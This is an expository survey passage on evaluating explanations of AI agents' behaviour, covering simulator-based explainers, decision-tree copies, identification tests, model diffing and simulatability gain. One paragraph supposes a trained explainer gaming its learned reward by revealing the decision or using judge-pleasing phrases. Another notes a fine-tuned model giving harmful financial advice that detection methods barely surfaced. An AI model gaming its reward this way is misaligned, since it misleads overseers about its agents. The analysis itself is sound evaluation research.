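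The approach draws on a psychological model in which people choosing among causes favour one that occurs with the outcome across many similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to blame the drink than the tree, because the driver would probably have hit something else if the tree had not been there.

AXIS gives a language model a description of the traffic and a question, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The model can then use four commands, which add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a given moment, or look up what one was doing. After each command, the software turns the result into text and the language model writes a provisional explanation. This continues until the model decides it has enough information, which took about five rounds on average, or until it reaches the limit of 10 rounds.

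In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. An example run goes roughly like this:

| Command | Result | Provisional conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Look up vehicle 1 | It was changing lanes to the right. | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane. |
| Make vehicle 0 stay in its lane | Both vehicles continue in the same lane. | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient. |
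| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane. | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1. |
| Look up vehicle 2 | It was giving way. | It had no influence on the decision. |

When GPT-4.1 explained the same lane change without the simulator, it claimed that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space. With the simulator, it correctly wrote that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid slowing down behind vehicle 1.

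#### What AXIS improved

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios, with up to five vehicles and three questions in each. For comparison, the same models also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how well each explanation matched one by the researchers, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to choose the car's goal and next action from four options. In this table, the first figure is without the simulator and the second is with it:

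| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Goal prediction (% right) | Action prediction (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

Without any explanation, Claude 3.5 chose the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent. Explanations that models wrote without the simulator did little to help it predict goals, and most lowered its score. AXIS raised goal prediction above 56 per cent for four of the five models, but its effect on action prediction was mixed.

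Gyevnár and colleagues report a 23 per cent improvement in goal prediction for four models, relative to the score without the simulator. For GPT-4.1, this is a gain of 14 percentage points. The percentages in the table fit 22 questions per model, so 14 points would mean three more correct answers.

The reported gains in correctness are probably too high. AXIS produces an explanation after every round, and the researchers reported results for the round that Claude 3.5 rated best on correctness and preference combined. The models without the simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of several ratings tends to raise the score even if the explanations are no better on average. A real user would not know which round to pick, and later rounds were not always better. In round seven, Llama tended to investigate a car it had not looked at before and base its whole explanation on the result.

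AXIS also struggled when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to treat everyone as following the rules of the road, and they never simulated a vehicle breaking them. A simulator can answer only the queries that the language model sends, so the expectations that led GPT-4 to mistake Search for Rescue can still limit the explanation.

An outside observer would also find it hard to use AXIS on a real car. The simulator has to reproduce how every vehicle would react, and in these experiments it did so by running the planning programs that controlled the vehicles. AXIS also gives the language model scores for the car planner's objectives, such as safety and efficiency. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest learning a simulator from recorded traffic where necessary. Removing vehicle 1 would then show how the learned model reacts, which may differ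 from how the real car would react.

### Training a language model to explain

The methods above use language models as they are. In *Policy-to-Language* (2025), Yang, Zeng and colleagues instead train a model specifically to explain an agent's decisions. According to the preprint of the AXIS paper by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), a separate model generates a reward for each sentence of an explanation, using flow matching, a technique for learning to produce samples that resemble the training data. Training can then strengthen the useful parts of an explanation and discourage the rest.

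A learned reward can only reflect the judgements it was learned from, and training can exploit the weaknesses of each kind of judgement. If the judgement is whether a reader can work out the agent's decision from the explanation, the simplest way to score well is to reveal the decision. Parfenova's chess explanations did this by naming the move. Deleting the named action would not entirely solve the problem, because "there is an unexplored room on its right" still reveals that the engineer went east.

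If the explainer is instead rewarded for explanations that a person or language model finds convincing, training will favour plausible explanations. The explainer could earn high rewards by describing every engineer as eager to clear rubble. In either case, it might also learn phrases that appeal to one judge, as the bird program of Hendricks and colleagues probably did with its classifier.

A better reward would depend on whether the reader can predict what the agent does in a different situation. Telling the reader that the engineer went east would then help little, while saying that it leaves rubble alone until it has seen every room would help a great deal. But scoring those predictions would again require rerunning the agent or having extensive recordings.

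### When the copy and the agent disagree

An explanation of a copy is an explanation of the agent only where the two behave alike. The usual measure is how often they choose the same action:

Agreement = (number of situations where the copy chooses the agent's action) / (number of situations tested)

Zhang and colleagues measured this over 5,000 runs from random starting positions:

| Agent | Agreement with its tree (%) |
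|---|---|
| Search engineer | 82.9 |
| Search medic | 87.7 |
| Rescue engineer | 96.4 |
| Rescue medic | 87.1 |
| Fixed, both agents | 100 |
| Pac-Man | 77.9 |
| BabyAI | 75.0 |

They attribute some of the disagreement, especially for the Search policy, to the tree's lack of memory of earlier situations. As a precaution, their system explains an action only if the tree also chooses it. This would leave about one in six of the Search engineer's actions unexplained, and users may be more likely to ask about actions that are hard to predict.

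The precaution does not guarantee that the reason is right. At (1, 0), a tree that had mistakenly learned the Rescue policy would also move east. Its action would match the Search engineer's, so the system would explain the move as a step towards rubble.

High average agreement can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose the Search and Rescue policies differ in only 5 situations out of every 100. A tree that copied Rescue perfectly would then agree with a Search engineer 95 per cent of the time, more than the real tree's 82.9 per cent. But it would disagree with the engineer in all 5 situations that distinguish the two policies, so it would lead the language model to the wrong strategy every time.

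An observer should therefore measure agreement separately in situations where the rival explanations predict different actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the situations most in need of explanation are often rare. In this example, a random test of 200 situations would include only about 10 decisive ones, so it is better to create more by rerunning the agent.

Changing one fact on the decision path also helps, by showing whether the agent and the tree both react. A tree can rely on a fact that merely tends to accompany the real cause. For example, if the medic is usually nearby when the engineer removes rubble, the tree might use the medic's position to predict the removal. If moving the medic changes the tree's choice but not the engineer's, the explanation should not mention the medic.

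Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not model causes, and the first version of their method describes the path only as rules that the agent may have used. But their prompt to the language model describes the facts on the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". Nothing in the prompt indicates that the tree matches the agent only partially, so the model will tend to present the tree's rules as the agent's reasons. Including how often the tree agrees with the agent in similar situations would give the model a basis for expressing less certainty.

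When nobody can rerun the agent, recordings can provide a weaker check. If a vehicle changed lanes after a car cut in, an observer cannot remove that car from real traffic, but can look for similar recorded moments when no car cut in. If the vehicle often changed lanes in those moments too, a simulator that keeps it in its lane every time is a poor guide to why it changed lanes.

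## Testing whether a description tells one agent from another

An identification test is the most direct way to check whether an explanation is discriminative. A reader gets one description and recordings of several agents, and picks the agent that the description is about. The test also works in reverse, with one agent and several descriptions.

With *k* candidate agents, a reader who guesses will be right 1/*k* of the time, or 50 per cent for two agents, 33 per cent for three and 25 per cent for four. A small group can beat this rate by luck. If 20 readers each choose among three agents, at least 11 have to be right before the probability of doing that well by guessing falls below 5 per cent.

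The recordings also have to show the agents behaving differently. The Search and Rescue policies of Zhang and colleagues both move the engineer east from (1, 0). If every clip showed only that move, readers given even a perfect description of the Search policy could only guess which agent it described.

### Choosing the rivals

The score depends heavily on which other agents are in the test. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each of three engineers has its own description, and 100 readers match each description to one of three videos. The Random engineer picks every move at random.

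| Description | Chose Search | Chose Rescue | Chose Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: "It heads straight for the next room it needs." | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| Rescue: "It takes short routes to where there is work to do." | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Random: "It wanders about with no clear aim." | 4 | 3 | 93 |

Readers were right 191 times out of 300, or 64 per cent, which is nearly twice the chance level. But the descriptions of Search and Rescue did not help readers tell those two engineers apart. When readers saw one of these descriptions and chose either Search or Rescue, they were right 98 times out of 195, about the same as tossing a coin. Readers shown the Search description were still right 48 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 33, because anyone can see that the Random engineer isn't heading for anything, and ruling it out raises a guesser's chance from a third to a half.

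Rivals that are nearly identical to the true agent make the test too hard. If two agents act differently in only one situation out of 1,000, the clips will rarely show the difference, and readers will fail with almost any description. The most useful rivals are agents that someone might confuse with the true one and that differ from it in a way that matters to the reader. Researchers should also publish the whole confusion table, since a total score can hide a pair of agents that nobody could tell apart.

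### Turning captions into a summary of the policy

SySLLM ("Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models") generates descriptions of whole policies, which its developers evaluated with an identification test. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, and an earlier preprint, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives some further details.

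Most of their agents move around MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of these, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent for 50 episodes, each a complete attempt at the task.
2. Caption every situation and every action. A rule-based program writes sentences such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", followed by the action, such as "move forward". It also records the reward so far.
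3. Give all the captions to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's policy. If the captions are too long for the model, the software splits them up, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries.
4. Generate ten summaries in this way and choose one.

To choose, the software converts each summary *T*ᵢ into a list of numbers, φ(*T*ᵢ), using a program that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. It then works out the average of the ten lists and each summary's distance from it:

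*c* = (1/10) Σ φ(*T*ᵢ)  and  *d*ᵢ = ‖φ(*T*ᵢ) − *c*‖

Admoni and colleagues had the software pick the summary fifth-closest to the average as a compromise. They say summaries near the average tend to make general statements, while those further away include more details that apply only in particular circumstances.

Many captions together can reveal a pattern in an agent's behaviour, though a single caption reveals nothing about its policy. One of the Unlock agents sees only a 3-by-3 block of squares and takes about 44 steps per episode, so 50 episodes produce over 2,000 captioned steps. From these captions, GPT-4 Turbo described the agent as following the wall on its right, moving forward until blocked and then turning. A reader can use this description to predict what the agent will do in a new room.

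But none of the four steps compares the agent with any other. The fifth-closest summary is typical of what GPT-4 Turbo writes about this agent, but it could be equally true of another. A method for selecting summaries that tell agents apart would keep the one that readers most often match to the right agent, much as Hendricks and colleagues rewarded their bird-description program when a classifier recognised the species from its description.

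### What experts and users made of the summaries

Admoni and colleagues first compared SySLLM's summaries with those of six graduate students who had experience of training agents. Each student watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers broke all the summaries into single points. Recall is the share of a student's points that SySLLM's summary also made, and precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the students accepted. A partial match counted as half. Three students assessed each agent, and these are the averages:

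| Agent | A point from its summary | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | Turns towards the nearest key or door | 69 | 86 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | Follows the wall on its right | 88 | 84 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Avoids moving balls, with some needless turns | 74 | 77 |
| Lava Gap | Consistently avoids lava | 79 | 81 |
| Red-Blue Doors | Opens the red door before the blue one | 87 | 83 |
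| Crossing | Heads for the green goal once it is in view | 91 | 80 |
| Crafter, resource-collector | Gathers wood, stone and drink first | 93 | 87 |
| Crafter, random | Keeps trying to make things without the materials | 90 | 93 |

Crafter is a larger world, similar to Minecraft. Both measures averaged 84 per cent overall. The students differed a good deal from one another. For the goal-directed agent, SySLLM's summary covered 92 per cent of one student's points but only 50 per cent of another's.

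High precision means that the points are mostly true, but a true point may fit many agents. According to the Red-Blue Doors summary, the task requires opening the red door first, so this point probably fits any agent that has learned the task. Both Crafter summaries include a point headed "Predictable Behavior", although one of the agents picks its actions at random. The point is in a sense correct, because the random agent fails in much the same way every time, but it doesn't help anyone tell the two agents apart.

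Admoni and colleagues then tested the summaries on 192 people recruited online, using the three Unlock agents. The goal-directed agent sees a 7-by-7 block of squares and opens the door in 93 per cent of episodes. The short-sighted agent succeeds in 77 per cent, and the random agent never does. The researchers compared SySLLM's text with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which summarises an agent by selecting clips of important and varied moments. A moment counts as important if the choice of action makes a big difference to the reward the agent expects.

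In the first task, participants watched a two-minute video of the goal-directed or short-sighted agent and then rated both kinds of summary. Text scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5 per cent of participants preferred it. One participant quoted in the preprint said the text revealed that the agent always turned right at a wall, and that someone without a background in coding would not have learned this from the video.

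The second task was an identification test. Participants saw a summary of one agent, either as text or as video, and had to find that agent among three 20-second clips. They did this once for each of the three agents. Both kinds of summary beat the chance level of 33 per cent for every agent, but there was no significant difference between them:

| Agent to identify | Odds ratio | *p*-value | Difference in confidence |
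|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | not significant |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | not significant |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | higher with text (*p* = 0.0008) |

The odds ratios and *p*-values come from the preprint. If the ratios compare text with video, as seems likely, participants did slightly worse with text for two agents and slightly better for the third, but all three differences could be due to chance. For the short-sighted agent, text made participants more confident without making them reliably more accurate. Participants strongly preferred text, but it did not measurably help them recognise the agent.

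The identification test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had chosen agents that behave very differently. According to its summary, the goal-directed agent finishes in 15 to 25 steps, which would rule out the random agent straight away if that agent appeared in one of the clips. Every participant had already watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent in the first task, so some may have recognised it.

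### Where two policies part

Two summaries can both be accurate and still not show how the agents differ. SySLLM's summary of the goal-directed Unlock agent mentions that it identifies keys effectively and adjusts its path to reach them, and the short-sighted agent's summary mentions much the same thing. A reader given only these two statements could not tell which agent each one describes, and making the statements more accurate would not help.

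Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, identified this problem in video summaries. The version of HIGHLIGHTS they used scores the importance of a situation *s* as the gap between the agent's best and second-best Q-values (the total rewards it expects from its actions):

Im(*s*) = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − second-highest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The same situations, such as a narrow escape from a car, are likely to be important for two good agents, and both agents are likely to make the same choice in them. Their videos will then look alike even if the agents behave differently in every other situation. If the videos show different situations, viewers can't see what each agent would have done in the other's situations.

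An alternative method, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations in which two agents choose different actions. One agent, the Leader, plays the game in a simulator. At every step, the software also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would choose. When the two choices differ, the software lets the Disagreer play on alone for 5 steps in Frogger, or 10 in a driving simulator, and records what happens. It then returns to the point where they disagreed and continues with the Leader. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader's choices determine which situations come up.

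This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial. Two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The software therefore compares where each agent has got to at the end of the extra steps:

Im = |*V*(Leader's last situation) − *V*(Disagreer's last situation)|

Here *V* is the sum of both agents' valuations of a situation, with each agent's Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the agents value the Leader's last situation at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. The two overtaking cars would score 0. The final video shows the five highest-scoring disagreements, with both agents on screen at once, and leaves out clips that overlap too much.

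Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to watch videos of Frogger agents and pick the better of two. The best of the three agents averaged about 110,000 points, one with poor vision of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos did poorly. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos did significantly better for all three pairs, including the two agents with similar scores.

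The results were less clear when 45 other people had to say how pairs of self-driving cars differed, such as which one gave higher priority to keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair, but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly. One car in that pair had learned to drive fast while keeping well back from the vehicle in front, but its lane was empty in the selected clips, so it drove faster than the other car and seemed to give distance a lower priority. Clips that show where two policies differ can therefore mislead viewers about why they differ.

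DISAGREEMENTS produces videos, but a writer could describe the same situations in words. For the search-and-rescue engineers, the description might be "With rubble beside it and one room still unexplored, this engineer goes to the room, while the other clears the rubble." Admoni and colleagues suggest comparative summaries as future work for SySLLM. Amitai and Amir rank disagreements using the agents' Q-values. An observer who lacks those values but can put both agents in the same situation can still find disagreements and rank them by visible results, such as how many victims each agent reaches.

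### Identifying an agent's goal

In another version of the test, readers try to identify an agent's goal. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) bases this version on debugging, in which a developer has to work out what a misbehaving agent is pursuing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

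The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for every pill and every ghost. Eating a pill lets Ms. Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant had to choose one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

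| Explanation | What the participant saw | Correct (%) | Mean rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past situation | Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0 | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7 | 3.50 |
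| Saliency map | A picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5 | 3.23 |

The sentence naming the next action is a caption, so its near-chance score is unsurprising. Participants still rated it almost as highly for understanding as the video, which was nearly twice as effective. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the caption, they were right only 21 per cent of the time.

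The result for predicted rewards resembles the invented table of engineers. Participants shown this explanation identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, and averaged about 30 per cent for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues point out that only the life-losing agent had negative predicted rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign alone. They had to tell the other goals apart by the size and frequency of the rewards, and mostly they could not. The overall score would probably have been lower if a second agent's predicted rewards had been negative.

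People's accuracy on a particular goal can also reflect how they guess. With the next-action caption, participants were right 46.5 per cent of the time when the agent was trying to survive. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions about this type of explanation, across all goals. Someone who chose it that often without reading the caption would be right about 36 per cent of the time when it was the true goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die.

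The saliency maps consistently misled people. For each of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Viewers presumably assumed that the highlighted objects mattered to the agent for the same reasons they would matter to a person.

Even with the video, goals that lead to similar behaviour were hard to tell apart. When the agent was collecting dots, 46 answers were pills and ghosts and only 41 were dots. Ms. Pac-Man eats dots on the way to almost anything, so a short clip may not show the difference.

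An outside observer could not produce most of these explanations. The predicted rewards come from agents that the researchers trained to output the reward they expect at each future step, and the saliency maps also require access to the agent. But an observer with a large archive of recordings could find a similar situation and show what the agent did next. The video's success is therefore encouraging, although plain footage of the agent did better than either explanation in words.

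### Matching profiles to language models

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, usually with another language model as the reader. In an early example, *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote profiles of nine models based on their answers on a particular topic. It might write, for instance, that a model understands Newton's laws but makes mistakes with action and reaction. Llama 3.1 405B then received the profiles of two models, along with each model's answers to a three-question quiz, and had to match the profiles to the answers. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

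Yang and colleagues compared the profiles with two simpler aids. One consisted of a few sample answers from each model, usually four. The other was a fixed rule that attributes the better set of quiz answers to whichever model scores higher on the topic overall.

| Topic | Profile (% right) | Sample answers (% right) | Fixed rule (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 75 | 71 | 72 |
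| School physics | 73 | 59 | 70 |
| School biology | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless or honest | 74 | 90 | 56 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80 | 95 | 60 |

On the seven school and college subjects that Yang and colleagues tested, the profiles averaged 69 per cent and the fixed rule 67. So most of the guesser's success could have come from the single fact that one model is better than the other. The nine models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so they often differed greatly in ability. A harder test would use models with equal scores that make different kinds of mistake.

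On the last two topics in the table, sample answers helped the guesser much more than profiles did, probably because of writing style. Some models often used stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", which the guesser could recognise without considering the model's decision. To check this, Yang and colleagues removed the models' reasoning and left only the final choice. In the school and college subjects, they had another model paraphrase the answers. The guesser's accuracy fell much further with sample answers than with profiles, and it was then more accurate with profiles. Parfenova made the same kind of check by removing the move from chess explanations.

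### Finding differences and putting them into words

Newer methods start from the differences between agents, as DISAGREEMENTS does. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It records each word's context and the probability each model gave the word, for about 80 million words of books, code, web pages and other text. A neural network sorts the words into overlapping groups, and the method keeps those where the two models' probabilities clearly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label for each group. One group contains "were" in phrases such as "if you were", and another contains exclamation marks after emotional statements.

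Labels like these are precise and reveal differences between models whose average scores are almost the same. But Tjuatja and Neubig evaluate the labels mainly by inspection, without testing whether a reader can identify a model from them. The method also needs the probabilities a model gives to words, which aren't available to an observer who sees only its answers.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, need only the answers. They give two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences and turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". They then test every hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

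- **Frequency** is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears in either model's answer more than in the other's.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model.

Testing on new prompts matters because a language model can always find some difference between two sets of texts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar precaution. A language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, then separate answers are used in a statistical test to determine whether to keep it. The procedure aims to limit false discoveries to about 5 per cent of the accepted differences.

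Even a careful comparison can miss a difference if its prompts don't bring it out. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that three of them had helped train, for an earlier study, to assume its user was female. Neither their method nor a rival one found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it any reason to.

### Recognising an agent by something trivial

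A description can pass an identification test by mentioning a difference that hardly matters. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the rival method's description was that the newer one used more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". This was true because those characters draw tables, which appeared in 13.9 per cent of the newer version's answers and 0.7 per cent of the older one's. Knowing this could help someone recognise the newer version, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to trust its advice.

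Another of their experiments shows that a description can matter a lot to users but do little to identify an agent. They compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The copy's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's 496, so "It gives much shorter answers" should identify the copy very often. "It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice" was always accurate when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the prompts. In a matching test with three random prompts, about 90 per cent of quizzes would contain no such case, so a guesser who had only this sentence would be right about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Most users would still much rather know about the harmful advice than the length.

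Researchers have tried to score importance separately. Kempf and colleagues have three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis is, and whether it is too narrow or too vague. *VibeCheck* (2024) measures whether a difference predicts which answers people prefer, as well as whether it identifies the model. These scores help filter out trivia, but they don't measure whether a reader can use the description to predict a harmful answer.

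Researchers can also expose a trivial clue by their choice of rivals. Suppose a Search engineer always turns on the spot before it leaves a room. "It turns round before leaving" would identify it perfectly among engineers that don't, but readers would learn nothing about what it does with rubble. If the researchers added a Rescue engineer with the same habit, readers could no longer tell the two apart from that description. But this works only for clues that someone has thought of. Asking readers what the engineer will do when it next comes across rubble is often more practical.

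## Testing whether people predict the agent better

Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the agent's choices. A reader who can predict what an engineer will do when it next finds rubble has learned something about its policy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, apply the idea to classifiers, which are programs that sort texts or rows of data into categories. They call a classifier simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. For an agent, the input is a situation and the behaviour is an action.

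A prediction is correct if it matches what the agent does, even if the action is foolish. In *InterroLang* (2023), participants guessed the outputs of language-processing models, and a guess counted as correct if it matched the output, even when the model was wrong. Participants who know a task well can find this difficult. Someone with experience of disaster sites may predict that an engineer will clear the rubble beside it. That could be the best move but still the wrong prediction for a Search engineer.

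### Next actions and changed situations

Researchers use two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, participants predict what the agent will do in a situation they have not seen it face. Often they predict only its next step. In counterfactual simulation, they see what the agent did in one situation and predict what it would have done if something had been different.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes how the two tests work for classifiers. In forward simulation, participants study 16 examples with explanations, then predict the classifier's output for new examples without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they see an example with its true label, the classifier's output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered version.

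In a forward test with the search-and-rescue agents, participants might see an engineer walking east and have to predict where it goes next. They can often answer correctly by assuming it will keep walking east. In a counterfactual test, they might see the same engineer walking past rubble towards an unexplored room, and have to predict what it would have done at that point if every room had already been explored. Its direction of travel is little help here. A participant who has learned that the engineer explores every room before clearing rubble will predict that it turns to the rubble, while one who has learned only that it ignores rubble will get this wrong.

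Counterfactual tests usually require rerunning the agent. A researcher who has only recordings has to find two recorded situations that differ in little except the fact in question.

### Simulatability gain

A high score may mean only that the agent is easy to predict. Simulatability gain allows for this by subtracting the accuracy people reach without the explanation:

Gain = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ] − (1/*n*) Σ 1[*c*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ]

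Here *a*ᵢ is the agent's action in situation *i*, *b*ᵢ is the participant's prediction with the explanation, *c*ᵢ is the prediction without it, and *n* is the number of predictions. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

When the same people predict before and after reading, the gain is also the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by *n*. The figures below are invented, with 100 predictions for each explanation:

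| Explanation | Right before | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40 | 35 | 5 | 70 | +30 |
| Vague | 40 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Convincing but false | 40 | 5 | 25 | 20 | −20 |

The two middle columns are worth publishing as well as the gain. An explanation that corrects 30 answers and spoils 30 has the same gain as one that changes nothing, but it would be much riskier to give to an operator.

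### Designing a fair test

A sound experiment with people could go as follows:

1. Choose situations where the policies that a reader might confuse lead to different actions. Run the agent to find out what it does in each.
2. Show participants a recording that stops before the action, and ask them to predict it.
3. Show them an explanation and ask again.
4. Give some participants, at random, a poor explanation or one by an expert in place of the explanation under test.
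5. Change the situation and ask for another prediction.

The choice of situations limits how large the gain can be. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the Search and Rescue policies differ in only 5 situations out of every 100. A participant who takes every engineer for a Rescue engineer would still predict a Search engineer correctly in 95 per cent of randomly chosen situations, so even a perfect explanation could add only 5 percentage points. In the five situations where the policies differ, the same participant would get every prediction wrong without the explanation. A researcher should report results from both random and decisive situations, because the random ones better indicate how much the explanation would matter in ordinary use, while the decisive ones are better evidence of whether the reader has understood the policy.

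The test needs a poor explanation for comparison because people may improve just by having a second try. They may look at the map again, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. If accuracy rises just as much after a poor explanation, the content of the good one probably had little to do with the improvement. As with the Frogger rationales, the most useful comparison is a sentence that fits the scene but describes a rival policy, and it should be about as long as the real explanation.

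An expert's explanation indicates how much a person could learn from a well-written account. But the expert has to know the policy, or their explanation may be wrong too.

The explanation should also not reveal the action participants have to predict. Forward simulation as described in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* avoids this by removing the explanations before the test, so participants have to apply what they learned from earlier examples. This is demanding because they also have to remember the explanations.

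### Early results with classifiers

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test on five ways of explaining classifiers of text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input to estimate which features mattered most, helped people predict the classifiers of tabular data. There was no clear evidence that it helped with text. A method that compares an input with typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. A composite of several methods was not clearly better.

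Other researchers had similar trouble with models that answer questions about pictures. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* reports that highlighting the relevant parts of a picture did not help people predict such a model's answers.

These results are from 2020 or earlier. They concern single outputs, and most of the explanations were highlights, rules or examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about sentences that explain an agent's behaviour. More recent work has tested such sentences directly and found larger benefits.

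### Predicting the search-and-rescue agents

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on 29 people, mainly university students. Each participant worked on eight cases from the search-and-rescue game, predicting the agent's next action in four and comparing explanations in the other four.

For the prediction cases, participants watched an animation of the agent without knowing anything about its policy. They predicted its next action, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

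- **Path-based:** a language model wrote it from the agent's decision path.
- **Record-based:** a language model wrote it from a sample of the agent's recorded behaviour.
- **Template:** software turned the path into plain sentences, without a language model.
- **Expert:** a person who knew the game wrote it.

The researchers intended the template as a lower bound on quality and the expert's explanation as an upper bound.

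People predicted significantly better with path-based explanations than with record-based ones, templates or no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct prediction under one condition by the odds under another. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For example, an odds ratio of 4 corresponds to an increase from 40 per cent correct to about 73 per cent.

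Unfortunately, the main text and the appendix attach the three ratios to different comparisons. The ranges in this table follow from the standard errors in the paper:

| Odds ratio in favour of path-based explanations | Range (95% confidence) | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 | 6.0 to 33 | record-based | no explanation |
| 18.1 | 5.4 to 61 | template | record-based |
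| 4.0 | 1.5 to 11 | no explanation | template |

The two versions differ on whether the weaker explanations helped. If the main text is right, path-based explanations beat record-based explanations and templates by much more than they beat no explanation, which means people predicted worse after reading a weaker explanation than they did with none. If the appendix is right, templates helped people predict better, and record-based explanations made little difference.

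A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose people were right 40 per cent of the time without an explanation. The published ratios would then imply roughly these percentages of correct predictions:

| Explanation | If the main text is right | If the appendix is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Path-based | 73 | 90 |
| Record-based | 16 | 34 |
| Template | 13 | 70 |

The 40 per cent is invented, and combining ratios from separate comparisons is only approximate, but the appendix is more likely to be right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before each prediction with one, so there were about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind of explanation. The comparison with the most data should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio with the smallest standard error is 14.2, which the appendix lists for predictions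 without an explanation. The main text's version would also mean that templates made people's predictions much worse, although they contain the same rules as the path-based explanations. An engineer has only five possible actions, so 13 per cent would be worse than random guessing.

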